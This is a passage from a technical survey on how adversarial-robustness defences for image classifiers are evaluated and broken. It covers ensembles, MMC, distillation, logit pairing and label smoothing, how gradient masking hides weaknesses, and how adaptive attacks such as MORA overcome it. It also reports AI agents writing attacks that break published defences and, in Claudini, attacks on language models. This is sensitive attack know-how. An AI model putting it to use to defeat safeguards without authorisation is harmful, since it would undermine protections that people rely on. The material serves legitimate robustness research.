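Suppose the codewords are 000000 for cat, 111100 for dog and 001111 for frog. The first member learns to separate dogs from everything else, and the third learns to separate cats from everything else. Any two codewords differ in four places. If the first member makes a mistake on a cat, the output is 100000, and the ensemble still answers "cat" because that is the nearest codeword. An attacker who wants the answer "dog" has to flip at least three of the four digits in which the cat and dog codewords differ. Because the members have learned different tasks, an adversarial example for one should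 be less likely to fool the others.

Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5, where no ten-class classifier can beat 10% against an effective attack. They interpreted the quick fall in accuracy as the limit grew as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that accuracy never fell to the level of guessing, and took this as a clear sign that something was blocking the attack.

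They found the probable cause in the code. Each member's raw output went through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. To compute the cross-entropy for the attack, the code then took a logarithm, applied softmax, and took another logarithm, which is numerically unstable. For example, a raw output of 20 gives a sigmoid value of 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), where s is its value, so the computed slope and the gradient are both zero.

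For their attack, Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner margin loss. They left the weights unchanged, and accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts, for 45 runs of 100 steps per image, and counted the attack as successful if any step produced a misclassification. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

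Most of the reported robustness therefore came from how the code computed the output. The redundancy in the codewords would correct a member that failed by chance, but an attacker who follows the gradient of the combined output shifts several digits at once.

### EMPIR

EMPIR, which Sen and colleagues published in 2020, gets its diversity from arithmetic. Its CIFAR-10 version has three members that decide by majority vote:

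- an ordinary full-precision network;
- a network with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations (the values passed between layers);
- a network with 2-bit weights and 2-bit activations.

A 2-bit number has only four possible values. Rounding to so few levels may erase small perturbations, but it also makes the output change in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that used the true gradient would get no useful information from the two low-precision members. Sen and colleagues accounted for this in their own tests by using a smooth substitute for the rounding whenever they computed gradients. They reported 13.5% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.1 after 40 PGD steps.

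Tramèr and colleagues began with the simplest attack they could think of, which was to average the three members' class probabilities and run 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of the average. This objective doesn't quite match the defence, because EMPIR counts votes. Suppose that, for an image of a cat, two members give dog 0.6 and cat 0.4 while the third gives cat 0.95. The ensemble already misclassifies the image as a dog by two votes to one, but the average still favours cat by 0.58 to 0.42. The attack would therefore keep trying to change the third member's prediction, even though its vote can no longer affect the result.

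Tramèr and colleagues reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, without using a better objective. The original evaluation used a limit of 0.1. Any perturbation within 0.031 is also within 0.1, so accuracy at 0.1 can't be higher than 1.5% on the same images. The original attack had therefore missed most of the adversarial examples.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

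A more recent defence combines the layers of a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere" in 2024. It makes several copies of the picture at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds the whole stack to one network. Small classifiers attached to several layers each produce a set of logits. A rule called CrossMax then combines them:

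1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's highest logit, so that no layer dominates just by producing large numbers.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. Use the third-highest remaining score for each class as the ensemble's score.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan made unusually strong claims. Using AutoAttack, they reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at the usual perturbation limit, without adversarial training and with little loss of clean accuracy. They also showed that a targeted attack towards "cat", starting from a blank image and with no limit on perturbation size, produced an image that looked like a cat. Earlier research had found such recognisable perturbations in networks that really were robust.

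Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and looked for masked gradients. They plotted the loss around a picture and found a surface full of spikes, most of which vanished when they switched off the randomness. They also tested the original evaluation's attack with a check devised by other researchers, which replaces the network's last layer with one that guarantees an adversarial example near every picture. The attack found these examples only 60% of the time.

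They built their own attack in stages. The main step was to replace CrossMax with a plain average during the search and then try the resulting pictures on the full defence. CrossMax takes each class's score mainly from one layer at a time, and a tiny change to the picture can change which layer that is, which probably explains why its gradients are a poor guide. The next step was to average the gradient over many random draws of the noise. The figures are accuracies in per cent on 100 test pictures at 8/255:

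| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Search with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Some of the same researchers had separately developed an attack based on Auto-PGD, which left 13.8% and 15.9% of pictures unbroken. Counting a picture as broken if either attack succeeded lowered these figures to 10.9% and 13.6%, barely below those for the better attack alone. The two attacks therefore failed on mostly the same pictures. The defence may really work on these pictures, or the attacks may share a weakness, since both use the plain average.

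These figures come from the second version of the critique. The first version reported lower accuracies because of a bug, which Fort discovered. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the perturbation limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations could grow to as much as ten times the limit. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

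As that mistake shows, an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy only if its perturbations stay within the limit. After the correction, the defence still had a measured robust accuracy of 11%. An ordinary network would score about zero at 8/255, so this may be a real gain, but it is far below both the original claim and the 44% that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps under AutoAttack.

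The 72% figure is harder to check because Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained their best results with larger models and longer training, and they didn't release those models. Zhang and colleagues could therefore test only what the public code produced.

### A random ensemble that resists AutoAttack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced an even larger gap between AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, but did not propose a defence. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the small network, on adversarial examples, with tiny weight updates and at most one pass through the data. The small network left images almost unchanged, but gradients computed through it became nearly useless to an attacker, even though it has no rounding or other component that normally causes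 this.

The ensemble combines three such models and picks one at random for each prediction or gradient request. In the version below, the classifiers behind the front ends also had adversarial training at a limit of 2/255. The figures are percentages of 500 CIFAR-10 pictures still classified correctly under attack at 8/255.

| | Clean | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Adaptive attack |
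|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Random choice of three | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |

Square Attack was the only part of AutoAttack that still worked against the single model, breaking it more than half of the time, because it doesn't use gradients. Random selection disabled this attack too. Square Attack compares the scores before and after each change, and when the two sets of scores come from different models, the comparison no longer shows whether the change helped.

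For their adaptive attack, Boytsov and colleagues left out the front end, since it hardly alters the picture. They made adversarial examples for the classifiers alone and tried them on the complete system. Using three models raised accuracy by almost 50 points under AutoAttack but by only three points under the adaptive attack, a gain within the margin of error for 500 pictures.

In another experiment, Boytsov and colleagues removed the front ends and made the members as different as they could. Each ensemble had two kinds of convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They trained three ensembles adversarially at different limits:

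| Training limit | Members attacked singly with PGD (average) | Ensemble under PGD | Ensemble under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30 | 64 | 29 |
| 4/255 | 47 | 67 | 42 |
| 8/255 | 52 | 64 | 47 |

Standard PGD did badly against the random ensembles because each gradient came from a randomly chosen member. The version of AutoAttack for randomised models averages over repeated draws, and it brought accuracy slightly below the members' own average. Its perturbations therefore succeeded no less often than perturbations tailored to each member, even though they had to work on whichever member was chosen. The comparison is rough because AutoAttack is stronger than PGD, but the large differences between the members' architectures seem to have added little or no robustness.

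### How far the results generalise

A successful attack proves that the model attacked is vulnerable, because anyone with the weights can check that the changes to the pictures are within the limit and that the model gets the altered pictures wrong. Tramèr and colleagues offered this evidence to the developers of all thirteen defences in their study, which also included the MMC loss. The developers of twelve replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

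These results are much weaker evidence against diverse ensembles in general. Tramèr and colleagues say they don't claim the techniques have no merit, and that some versions may well improve robustness. They chose defences that leading conferences had accepted and that each illustrated a different idea, and they reported every one they chose. That protects against picking only the easy targets, but three broken ensembles are still a small sample. The sample doesn't include DVERGE or TRS, which came out later and held up better under long PGD runs.

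ADP had been tested with an attack that stopped too early, the error-correcting ensemble had unstable arithmetic, and "Ensemble everything everywhere" had noise and a combining rule that spoiled the gradients. Once the attackers had fixed these problems, following the gradient of the combined output was enough, as the theory had suggested, and they needed no special method to overcome the members' disagreement. But the members of these ensembles may never have had very different weaknesses. ADP, for instance, controls only the predictions on clean pictures. If so, the attacks refute particular ways of producing diversity and leave the principle untested. Testing it requires running one strong attack on many kinds of ensemble, which was the purpose of a later attack called MORA.

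Zhang and colleagues similarly think that a record of failures should raise the standard of proof for a new defence without ruling the idea out. They point out that researchers once tried adversarial training and wrongly dismissed it.

### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

All of these attacks took expert labour, which limits how many ensembles anyone can test this way. Tramèr and colleagues thought this labour was unavoidable, arguing informally that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The evidence at the time supported them, because AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that they had broken completely. But their argument applies to an attack fixed in advance, not to an AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it.

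Two of the same researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped to test that possibility with *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 implementations of published defences and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images, keeping the changes within the usual limit. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them falls below half its clean accuracy.

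In that version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 11 of the 51 published defences, or about 21%. It got 31 of them to run in a usable form, computed gradients for 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures were defences it never got running in a usable form. It also failed against masked gradients. When the gradient pointed in a useless direction, the agent never worked out how to fix it, which is the step that makes an attack adaptive.

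Agents reduced the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from 85.0% to 2.0%. But their best attack on the error-correcting ensemble reduced its accuracy only from 89.0% to 62.9%, although people had brought it below 5% in 2020. Their best attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" reduced its accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%. The agents didn't break EMPIR either.

Progress was quick. In the final version, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences by itself and that all the agents together broke 37%. Together, the agents broke 87% of the teaching exercises. The highest possible score on the published defences is well below 100%, because some are adversarially trained and may really keep more than half of their accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, keeps just over half under AutoAttack.

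These scores come from models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a lower bound on what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty earlier methods. The paper proposes such automated research as the minimum test for any new defence. The 2020 claim still holds for fixed suites such as AutoAttack, but not for automation in general, since agents have already broken published defences by writing attacks for them. An agent's failure to break an ensemble remains weak evidence that the ensemble is robust, as the error-correcting codes showed.

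## Attacks built against changed loss functions

A standard attack on a classifier follows the gradient of softmax cross-entropy. When developers train a network with a different loss, its logits can fall in a range where that gradient is useless, and the attack fails whether or not the network is robust. Attackers have found this fault, or a related one, in several defences that change the loss or the output layer, including MMC.

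### How MMC training hides the gradient

An MMC network's logits are minus the squared distances from the picture's features to the ten class centres. If the features of a cat picture sit exactly on the cat centre, the cat logit is 0 and the other nine are −222.2. Softmax then gives each wrong class a probability of

e^(−222.2) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹⁷

The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores values too far below that as zero. The gradient of cross-entropy is then exactly zero, as with the inflated logits in the first section, and PGD has no direction to follow.

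Moving the features a little doesn't help. They must move 7.45 units to reach the boundary with the dog class, for example, and each unit towards the dog centre narrows the gap between the two logits by 29.8. The dog probability stays at zero until the gap falls below about 104, which happens after 4.0 units, so an attacker who relies on cross-entropy gets no gradient for more than half of the distance.

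Trained networks don't put every test picture exactly on its centre, so some pictures do give a usable gradient. But when Tramèr and colleagues looked at the logits of an MMC network, the largest tended to be near 0 and the rest near −200. (Their formula for the logits leaves out the square. Unsquared distances would be only about 15, so the network must have used squared ones.)

The Carlini–Wagner margin loss avoids the problem because it uses the logits directly. For features z and centres μ, the margin between dog and cat is

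−‖z − μ_dog‖² + ‖z − μ_cat‖² = 2z · (μ_dog − μ_cat)

The other terms cancel because all the centres have the same length. The remaining expression is linear in z, so its gradient with respect to the features is constant, with a length of 29.8.

Minimising the distance to the dog centre also works. At the cat centre, the gradient of ½‖z − μ_dog‖² has length 14.9, and descending it leads straight to the dog centre. Once the features are within 7.45 of that centre, every other centre is further away, so the network classifies the input as "dog". The untargeted attack of Pang and colleagues instead pushed the features away from the cat centre, which does not provide this guarantee.

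### Why rescaling the logits was not enough

Dividing the logits by a large constant is an older remedy for vanishing gradients. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MMC, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 24% to 18%.

The arrangement of the centres may explain this. Dividing by 100 turns the logits into 0 and −2.22, which gives each wrong class a probability of about 0.055. The gradient is no longer zero, but all nine wrong classes contribute to it equally. Since the ten centres sum to zero, these contributions combine to move the features towards the origin, which is equally far from every centre. The features must travel 10 units in that direction before the cat class loses its lead, compared with 7.45 units straight towards one wrong class. A smaller constant would let the nearest wrong class dominate the gradient, but too small a constant would make the gradient zero again.

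Cross-entropy can mislead an attacker in this way on any network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an attacker of a ten-class model can reach either of two predictions:

| | True class | One wrong class | Each other class | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Right |
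| Concentrated | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the spread-out prediction over the real adversarial example. When the logits are heavily rescaled, the attack on MMC tends towards a similar kind of prediction.

### The 2020 re-evaluation of MMC and a dispute about it

Tramèr and colleagues then removed softmax from the attack and instead minimised the squared distance between the image's features and the centre of each wrong class in turn. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. The undefended cross-entropy network had kept at most 1% accuracy under targeted PGD in the original tests, so MMC had no advantage left at the usual limit.

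Tramèr and colleagues also criticised the original evaluation. They incorrectly wrote that the defence "does not perform an analysis of robustness to adaptive attacks" and that it had used standard attacks on cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues set out adaptive attacks in the main text and an appendix, and reported MMC's white-box results under those attacks. They also trained a network with only two features to plot the path of each attack, and found that the adaptive version moved the features much more efficiently than the ordinary one. Their targeted attack minimised the distance to a wrong centre, the same objective that Tramèr and colleagues later used.

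How could the same objective leave 26.6% accuracy in one paper and under 0.5% in the other? The published details compare as follows:

| | Pang and colleagues, targeted | Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Distance to a wrong centre | Distance to a wrong centre |
| Wrong classes tried per picture | One | All nine |
| Limit | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.031 |
| Steps | 50; no further fall at 100 or 200 | Not stated |
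| Random restarts | "Several" | Not stated |
| Accuracy left | 26.6% | Under 0.5% |

The most likely explanation is the number of wrong classes. The MMC network classified 92.7% of the pictures correctly, and 26.6% were still classified correctly after an attack aimed at a single wrong class, a survival rate of 28.7%. If each new target were an independent attempt with the same odds, 0.6% of all pictures would survive four targets and 0.2% would survive five. The attempts aren't independent, because some pictures are harder to attack than others whichever class is targeted. But the nine targets would only need to be as effective as about five independent ones to explain the result.

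Extra steps probably matter less, because Pang and colleagues saw no change beyond 50. Restarts are harder to rule out, because they ran each attack several times to make their results reliable but don't say whether one success in any run counted as a break. The two groups may also have attacked different trained networks. Running the original 50-step attack on all nine classes would settle the question, but neither paper reports that test.

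The released code may explain the mistaken criticism. Pang and colleagues' repository, *Max-Mahalanobis Training*, relies on an attack library whose default objective is cross-entropy. According to the instructions, users who want an adaptive attack should replace the loss by hand in one of the library's files. If the instructions were the same in 2020, anyone who ran the listed commands without that edit would have run an attack with cross-entropy as its objective.

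The 24% starting figure is ambiguous. It matches the 24.8% that Pang and colleagues reported for their untargeted attack on the distance loss. If Tramèr and colleagues took it from there, the fall from 24% to 18% compares two different objectives and doesn't measure the effect of rescaling. None of this affects the final result, because a successful attack proves that the network was vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues misidentified the tests the developers had run, but they correctly concluded that those tests had missed most of the adversarial examples.

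Tramèr and colleagues left it to readers to try PGD on the margin loss. The calculation above gives some reason to expect this attack to work, since the margin has a constant gradient in feature space. The attack could still fail, because the attacker has to move the features by changing pixels.

### Defensive distillation: larger logits

MMC's extreme logits reminded Tramèr and colleagues of defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016. It trains two networks of the same design:

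1. Train the first network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before softmax. The strongest version used T = 100.
2. Use the first network's probabilities as training labels for the second network, again dividing by T.
3. Classify new pictures with the second network, but without the division.

The distilled network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual to make up for their division during training, and they stay that large when the division stops. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits for each picture added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

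Larger logits disrupted the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, but they don't move any picture further from the decision boundary. That attack chose pixels by their effect on the logits and weighted every logit equally. A rise from −100 to −90 in an unlikely class counted as much as a fall from 10 to 0 in the leading class, although only the fall has any real effect on the probabilities.

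Carlini and Wagner followed the gradient of the probabilities instead, after dividing the logits by T. Their attack forced a chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of pictures for a distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. For an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of pictures, changing 45 pixels on average. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so these results don't show that distillation makes a network weaker, but they give no sign that it protects one.

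Dividing the logits by T worked much better on distilled networks than on MMC networks. Distilled networks are trained with that division, so restoring it returns the probabilities to their normal range. MMC networks are trained without a temperature, so no constant is known in advance to suit them.

### Logit pairing and logit squeezing: smaller logits

Two years later, other developers tried to make logits smaller or more alike. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed three such methods in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018):

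- Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unrelated, unaltered pictures.
- Logit squeezing penalises large logits directly.
- Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of a picture and those of an adversarial version of it.

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing need almost no extra computation. Adversarial logit pairing has to generate adversarial examples throughout training, as adversarial training does, so it doesn't save much computation over that method.

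*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) argues that because adversarially trained networks have smaller gaps between their logits, a simple penalty on the logits might reproduce their robustness without the heavy computation of adversarial training. But shrinking the logits does not by itself make an attack harder. In the cat photograph from the first section, the cat logit leads the dog logit by 2. If changing every pixel by ε can shrink this lead by 100ε, the attack succeeds at ε = 0.02. Dividing all the logits by 10 cuts the lead to 0.2, but the attacker now shrinks it by only 10ε, so the attack still succeeds at 0.02. A penalty on the logits helps only if training reduces the network's response to pixel changes by a larger factor than it reduces the lead, and the penalty does not ensure this.

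Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, retrained all three kinds of network and searched for better PGD settings. The limits were 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual one. The figures are percentages of test pictures still classified correctly:

| Training | MNIST, 1 run of 40 steps | MNIST, 10,000 runs of 200 | CIFAR-10, 1 run of 10 steps | CIFAR-10, 100 runs of 400 |
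|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 88.9 | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |

The two methods that needed little compute lost nearly all their accuracy under attack, while those that trained on adversarial examples lost much less. On MNIST, a larger step size and 200 steps cut logit squeezing's accuracy to 39.0% in a single run, and restarts accounted for the rest of the drop. Plots of the loss around individual images showed many separate peaks, so PGD's result depended on its starting point. An image that only one run in a thousand can break has a 99.9% chance of surviving a single run, but about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

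SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, did not expose the problem. With a batch of 8,192, it left logit squeezing at 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, when the true upper bound was 5.0%. Like PGD, SPSA climbs the loss step by step and can get stuck at a local peak. Pang and colleagues had used SPSA with the same batch size as evidence that MMC didn't mask gradients, and this result is a further reason to give that evidence little weight.

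The few per cent that remained on MNIST may be a real gain over ordinary training or may reflect adversarial examples that even 10,000 runs missed. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which proposes a different way to limit logits, similarly sums up the evidence on squeezing, saying that it seems mostly to mask gradients but can slightly improve robustness against attacks that don't use them.

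Adversarial logit pairing also failed on a larger data set, because it slowed the search for adversarial examples without removing them. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks at 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a released model. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered accuracy a lot, and runs of up to 1,000 steps lowered it to 0.6%. The attack produced the chosen wrong label on 98.6% of images.

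Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said their published figures came from other models that they hadn't released. Mosbach and colleagues also objected that Engstrom and colleagues had tested a version whose classification loss used only clean pictures. Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining logit pairing with training on a mixture of clean and adversarial pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues also noted that the version they analysed differed from the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. It minimised the classification loss on clean pictures, and it generated training examples aimed at particular wrong classes instead of searching for the perturbation that raised the loss most. When Mosbach and colleagues tested a released pairing model on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the data set, its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

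### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training labels rather than the loss formula. In a ten-class problem, the target probabilities might be 0.9 for the true class and 0.011 for each other class. The loss is then lowest when the true-class logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9/0.011), or about 4.4, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows. Goibert (2019) reported in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* that, on three data sets, smoothing generally improved accuracy under FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and two other attacks, without increasing training time.

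A logit lead of 4.4 is far too small to cause the rounding problem that affected MMC, but a large enough gradient can still point the wrong way. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested this by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and trying them on one trained with heavy label smoothing. The smoothed network was 8.15% accurate on PGD examples, while two adversarially trained networks were 85.15% and 88.63% accurate on the same kind of attack. The paper concludes that smoothing changes the direction of the gradient, so following it usually misses adversarial examples that other methods can find.

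This kind of misdirection can also cause attacks that use the margin loss to fail. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) names label smoothing as one of its major causes. An attack on the margin has to raise the highest wrong-class logit and lower the true-class logit at once, and these two goals can conflict. The paper illustrates the problem with a one-input model whose only adversarial examples are to the left of the starting point. Moving left raises the wrong-class logit, but moving right lowers the true-class logit more steeply. The steeper slope determines the sign of the combined gradient, so PGD moves right and stops at the edge of the permitted range, where the model's answer is still correct.

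Their remedy is to use only one of the two logits in the early steps of each run, switching logits between restarts, and then to use the full margin. They tested it on 17 defences based on adversarial training. For six of them, accuracy was more than two points lower than under the best single attack they compared it with. On four models with highly unbalanced gradients, raising the wrong-class logit alone worked better than using the whole margin. An attacker who replaces cross-entropy with a margin loss therefore removes one known obstacle but still needs to try other objectives.

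### Has any changed loss held up without adversarial training?

None of the re-evaluated losses kept a large gain at the usual perturbation limits without adversarial examples in training. MMC's accuracy fell below 0.5% on CIFAR-10. Logit squeezing's fell to 1.7%, though at twice the usual limit. The squared-error networks of Hu and colleagues had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but their advantage of about five points at 2/255 is the clearest sign of a small effect that survives a stronger test. These results fit the theoretical objection that a loss computed only on training images doesn't constrain the network's output on nearby images, though they don't prove that no loss could work.

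Softmax probabilities fall off exponentially, which can make a network very confident about unusual inputs. A later proposal, softRmax, makes them fall off polynomially instead. Its developers reported higher accuracy under five attacks, including two black-box ones, and said that the gain didn't depend on masked gradients. In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, Ingendaa (2024) repeated some of their experiments and added two attacks that look for small perturbations. Ingendaa found that softRmax helped against white-box attacks but not black-box ones. Masked gradients would produce this pattern, because black-box attacks don't use the network's gradients. Ingendaa calls for more research before drawing a firm conclusion, and the thesis doesn't compare softRmax with adversarial training.

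Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 change the loss used in adversarial training, so they don't test whether a new loss can work without that training. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) smooths the loss so that a quick form of adversarial training works against attackers who change only a few pixels. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives the attacker and the defender separate objectives during training, which avoids the mistake shown in the paper's ten-class example.

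*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) adds a smoothness term to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. The paper proves that bringing the new loss close to its minimum over a given set of models also brings the error rate under attack close to its own minimum. This property is useful in a training loss, but it doesn't determine how low the minimum error rate is.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) starts from the adversarial training loss and replaces it with an upper bound. If f(x) is the vector of logits for a picture x, δ is the perturbation, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits and H is a cap on the loss's curvature, the bound has the form

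L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + ∇L · (f(x + δ) − f(x)) + ½H‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

The last term penalises the squared change in the logits between a picture and its perturbed version, much as adversarial logit pairing did in 2018. Both require a perturbed version of every training picture.

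## One attack run on many diverse ensembles

The attacks on ensembles described so far each targeted one design, and none covered GAL, DVERGE or TRS. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) ran a single attack on all three and on ADP, using the same protocol. MORA stands for "model-reweighing attack", because the attack keeps changing the weight it gives each ensemble member.

### Why ordinary attacks stall

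Yu and colleagues give two reasons why PGD misses adversarial examples on these ensembles. One is that the ensembles average their members' softmax probabilities, which can make a member's contribution to the gradient tiny. If there are only two classes and a member's logits differ by 2, a small change in that difference changes each probability by 0.105 times as much. If they differ by 20, the factor is 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the average hardly changes when that member's logits do. Rounding can then reduce the gradient to zero, as it did in the error-correcting ensemble.

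The other reason is that members trained to have different gradients can pull the attack in opposing directions, so the gradients' sum is small or misleading. This explanation fits GAL well, since its ideal gradients add up to zero. It fits the other methods less well, because gradients at right angles still add up to a useful direction, as the earlier calculation showed. ADP separates the members' wrong-class probabilities, although Yu and colleagues say at one point that it separates their gradients.

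An attacker doesn't have to fool most of the members either. Suppose three members see an altered picture of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Cat logit minus dog logit | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.02 | 0.98 | −3.89 | Dog |
| Member B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | Cat |
| Member C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | Cat |
| Ensemble | 0.407 | 0.593 | −3.08 | Cat, 2 to 1 |

Two members are right, but A is so confident in dog that the averaged probabilities and the summed logits both favour it. Only a majority vote gives the right answer. Against eight-member ensembles, MORA usually succeeded after fooling about three members when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and about two when it summed logits.

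### How the attack works

Each step of MORA starts from the current altered picture:

1. Compute every member's logits and the ensemble's output. Stop if the ensemble is already wrong.
2. Give each member that is still right a weight equal to the rate at which the ensemble's lead shrinks as that member's lead shrinks. Give fooled members a weight of zero.
3. Add up the members' logits using these weights.
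4. Divide this sum by the gap between its true-class value and its highest wrong-class value, which makes the gap exactly 1. Do the same to the ensemble's own output.
5. Mix the two results in proportions λ and 1 − λ, compute the cross-entropy of the mixture, and take a PGD step.

The step size starts at twice the perturbation limit and shrinks towards zero, and each step keeps some momentum from the last. For an ensemble of M members that averages probabilities, the weight in step 2 is

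w = s_w · (1 + s_t − s_w) / M

where s_t is the member's probability for the true class and s_w is its highest wrong-class probability. Suppose that, before the attack on the cat picture, A gave cat 0.60 and the other two gave it 0.95. A's weight would be 0.4 × 1.2 / 3 = 0.16, and the others' would be 0.05 × 1.9 / 3 = 0.03. The attack would push about five times as hard on A, the member closest to a mistake.

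Once A is wrong, its weight is zero and the reweighted sum concentrates on B and C. The rest of the mixture is the ensemble's own output, which still includes A. This matters here because the attack succeeds by making A very confident. Yu and colleagues therefore try several values of λ, from 0 (only the ensemble's output) to 1 (only the reweighted members).

MORA's weighting is closer to PGD's than it seems. With two classes, w equals 2p(1 − p)/M, where p is the member's probability for the true class, and the ordinary gradient of the averaged probability weights the members in the same proportions. In exact arithmetic, both attacks would therefore move in the same direction until a member is fooled. The match is looser with ten classes, but it suggests that much of MORA's advantage comes from dropping fooled members and avoiding rounding errors. When Yu and colleagues removed the reweighting,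 the attack progressed faster at first but struggled to improve after about ten steps.

A later paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), explains why the division in step 4 helps. It compares the size of the gradient with the worst rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, which it puts at 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With two classes and a logit gap of 20, cross-entropy multiplies the gradient by about 2 × 10⁻⁹, far less than that error. Dividing by the gap raises this factor to 0.013. The paper also derives the best gap to scale to, which is 1.28 for two classes. MORA loses little by scaling to 1, because using 1.28 would make the gradient only 4% larger.

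### Results at a limit of 0.01

Yu and colleagues tested ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. They used existing trained networks for ADP, GAL and DVERGE, but none were available for TRS, so they trained their own with its official code. PGD ran for 500 steps per image, split over five random starts. MORA ran for up to 1,400 steps, with 100 for each of five values of λ and 100 towards each of the nine wrong classes. AutoAttack ran for up to 4,900.

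The table gives the percentage accuracy of ensembles that average probabilities, as all four defences do. "Nominal" is the figure Yu and colleagues use as the earlier estimate of robust accuracy.

| Defence | Members | Clean | Nominal | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.9 | 29.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| ADP | 5 | 93.3 | 25.1 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| ADP | 8 | 93.5 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
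| GAL | 3 | 89.4 | 19.5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GAL | 5 | 90.9 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 23.9 | 16.1 |
| GAL | 8 | 92.5 | 56.3 | 53.4 | 37.5 | 27.4 |
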